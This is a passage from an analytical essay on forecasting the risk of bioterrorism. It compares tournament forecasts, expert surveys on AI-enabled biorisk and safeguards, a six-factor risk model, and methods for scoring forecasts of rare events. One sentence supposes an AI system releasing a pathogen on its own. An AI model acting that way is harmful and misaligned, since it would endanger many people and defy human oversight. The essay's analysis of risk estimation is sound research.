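| Outcome | Median superforecaster | Median biorisk expert |
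|---|---|---|
| Non-state biological attacks that kill at least 1,000, by 2050 | 1 expected | 2 expected |
| Non-state biological attacks that kill more than 100,000, by 2050 | 0.038 expected | 0 expected |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The top row is almost exactly a forecast of mass-casualty attacks, but it covers only biological weapons. One expected attack spread evenly over 28 years is a risk of about 3.6 percent a year, and two is about 7 percent. The higher figure exceeds the upper limit of 6 percent a year that the rule of three gives after 50 years without an attack. The experts' forecast is therefore hard to reconcile with the past unless the danger is growing.

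Participants disagreed about what the past rate was and how far back to look. Some wanted to count only confirmed and successful uses of a biological weapon. Others wanted to include attempts and suspected uses, or even cases in which somebody would have used such a weapon if they could have got one. Most settled on counting only events that would have met the terms of the question, which gives a base rate of zero for non-state attacks of this size. Williams notes that there is not even a suspected case of such an attack. For states, most used a rate above zero because of Japan's biological attacks on China during the Second World War.

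The forecasts of one or two attacks therefore came almost entirely from arguments about the future. Most teams expected technology to let more people make dangerous pathogens. But many participants doubted that anyone would choose a weapon that is hard to aim when guns, bombs and poisons are available. This is much the same dispute over means and motive as before, and the tournament did not resolve it.

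Both groups evidently rejected the constant-rate assumption. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risk of a pandemic from an engineered pathogen. Both groups expected this risk to be higher from 2030 to 2050 than before 2030, and then to fall after 2050. The experts expected it to nearly double in the middle period. These estimates are uncertain enough that the rise may not be real.

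The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no attack by terrorists or states to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet gave a 3 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The second estimate also covers accidents and the 50 years after 2050, which might explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular ways a disaster could happen, or may have been thinking of other ways, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

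There were also only 14 experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven of the 14 answered the final questions about catastrophe and extinction. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they acknowledged in a reply to a reader that their experts were probably more worried than most people in the field. The superforecasters have a better record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. We cannot yet judge from the outcome which group to believe, because even at the experts' rate there was about a 75 percent chance of four years without an attack.

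### Risk with and without advanced AI

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if AI models reached certain levels of ability, and if governments and companies took precautions.

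The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam of practical laboratory knowledge. The estimate was 1.25 percent if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

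The historical record provides little basis for choosing between these estimates. The chance of 50 years without an attack would be 86 percent if the annual risk were 0.3 percent, and 47 percent if it were 1.5 percent. The experts' fivefold increase therefore depends on their beliefs about what holds attackers back, especially whether the main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already met this condition by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the median expert's estimate should then have been 1.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent.

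A later survey gives some reason to doubt that experts' estimates would jump fivefold because of a test score. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a very similar outbreak in 2028, some months after the model had passed the test. The median answer was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were not the same group and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Half of the answers fell between 0.005 and 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The definition also covered accidents, so the risk of a deliberate attack alone must be lower.

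### A model with six parameters

A forecast can break the risk into parts instead of estimating it directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, does this for epidemics started by an individual or a very small group. It leaves out larger groups, states, and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person.

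The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a suitable virus, the share the authorities would stop or miss, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three types of people. In his AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and technology graduates to make such a virus and helps people plan an attack.

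| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

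These central figures imply about one attempt every 60 years at present and one every five years with AI, before allowing for anyone the authorities stop. People with doctorates would make about half of the attempts at present and a tenth with AI. Lone attackers would thus move from roughly the experts' world to something closer to the amateurs' world.

Righetti supposes that one attack in five would cause an epidemic, that the epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, and that no further safeguards are added. On these assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. He puts the cost of the increase at roughly $100 billion a year, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

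Nobody has done what the model describes, so the historical count is zero for the whole event and for several of its parts. Righetti fills the gaps with case studies of bioterrorism, interviews, survey data and *reference classes*, which are sets of comparable events in other fields that are common enough to count. For example, an analyst might estimate how rarely trained people set out to kill strangers by looking at other professions whose members have the means to kill many people. This is better than inventing a number, but the dispute then becomes which events are comparable. Ordinary murders and attempted mass murders, for instance, would give very different rates.

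The willingness to try is probably the hardest of the six to estimate. If the true shares willing to try were ten times higher, the risk would be about ten times higher too, and the record of the past 50 years would not rule that out. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 93 percent at Righetti's baseline and 47 percent at ten times the baseline. His 90 percent ranges are wide, running from 0.02 to 1.4 percent a year for the baseline and from 0.15 to 13 percent with AI.

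Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 percent a year at baseline and 0.6 percent with AI, quite close to Righetti's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had seen his analysis. The recent studies also have contributors in common, as the forecasts of 2005 and 2008 did. Righetti helped to write the 2025 survey, and Bridget Williams, its lead author, co-wrote the account of the tournament and helped with the survey of his reviewers. The studies' figures should therefore count as one body of opinion with some variation rather than three separate confirmations.

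### How to score forecasts of rare events

Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If no attack happens, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect 0. When events are rare, a forecaster who always says zero will therefore beat anyone who gives higher probabilities until an attack happens. A logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily. It uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

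Neither rule is very informative after only a few quiet years. Suppose we want to know whether the yearly risk is 0.3 or 1.5 percent, the two main figures in the 2025 survey. Each quiet year favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.012, so it would take about 250 quiet years to favour that figure by 20 to 1.

Scoring the same people on related questions that resolve sooner is more practical. Parry and colleagues did this with the laboratory trial of novices, in which about 7 percent of people with only the internet and 5 percent of those with AI completed the main tasks. Superforecasters had predicted 8 and 16 percent respectively, and virologists 30 and 40 percent. Knowing the subject apparently did not help the virologists, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. However, the groups were small and this was a single trial.

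The 15 people who did best on the trial gave a median risk of 0.18 percent for a large outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone. Sixty-five people answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Doing well on a related question is only a modest reason to trust someone's forecasts of epidemics, since the trial did not test whether they understand what attackers want.

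Together, the surveys also show that forecasts can err in either direction. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, but they underestimated how quickly it would improve on the virology exam, so a general rule that experts exaggerate would have been wrong about the exam.

Forecasters can also predict what an attack would look like rather than when it will happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI may happen. The paper, co-written by Antonia Juelich, the researcher who interviewed former Boko Haram members, also examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute.

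If such an attack happens, investigators could mark each of the nine predictions right or wrong, which would be far more informative than only recording whether an attack occurred by a deadline. The results would not be independent, because they would all concern one event, and a single unusual attack could prove several predictions wrong. People would also need to agree beforehand on what makes an attack "major" and how much help from AI makes it "AI-enabled", or they could end up in the same position as Rees and Pinker. The predictions describe how an attack would happen, so none of them could be scored after a decade without one.
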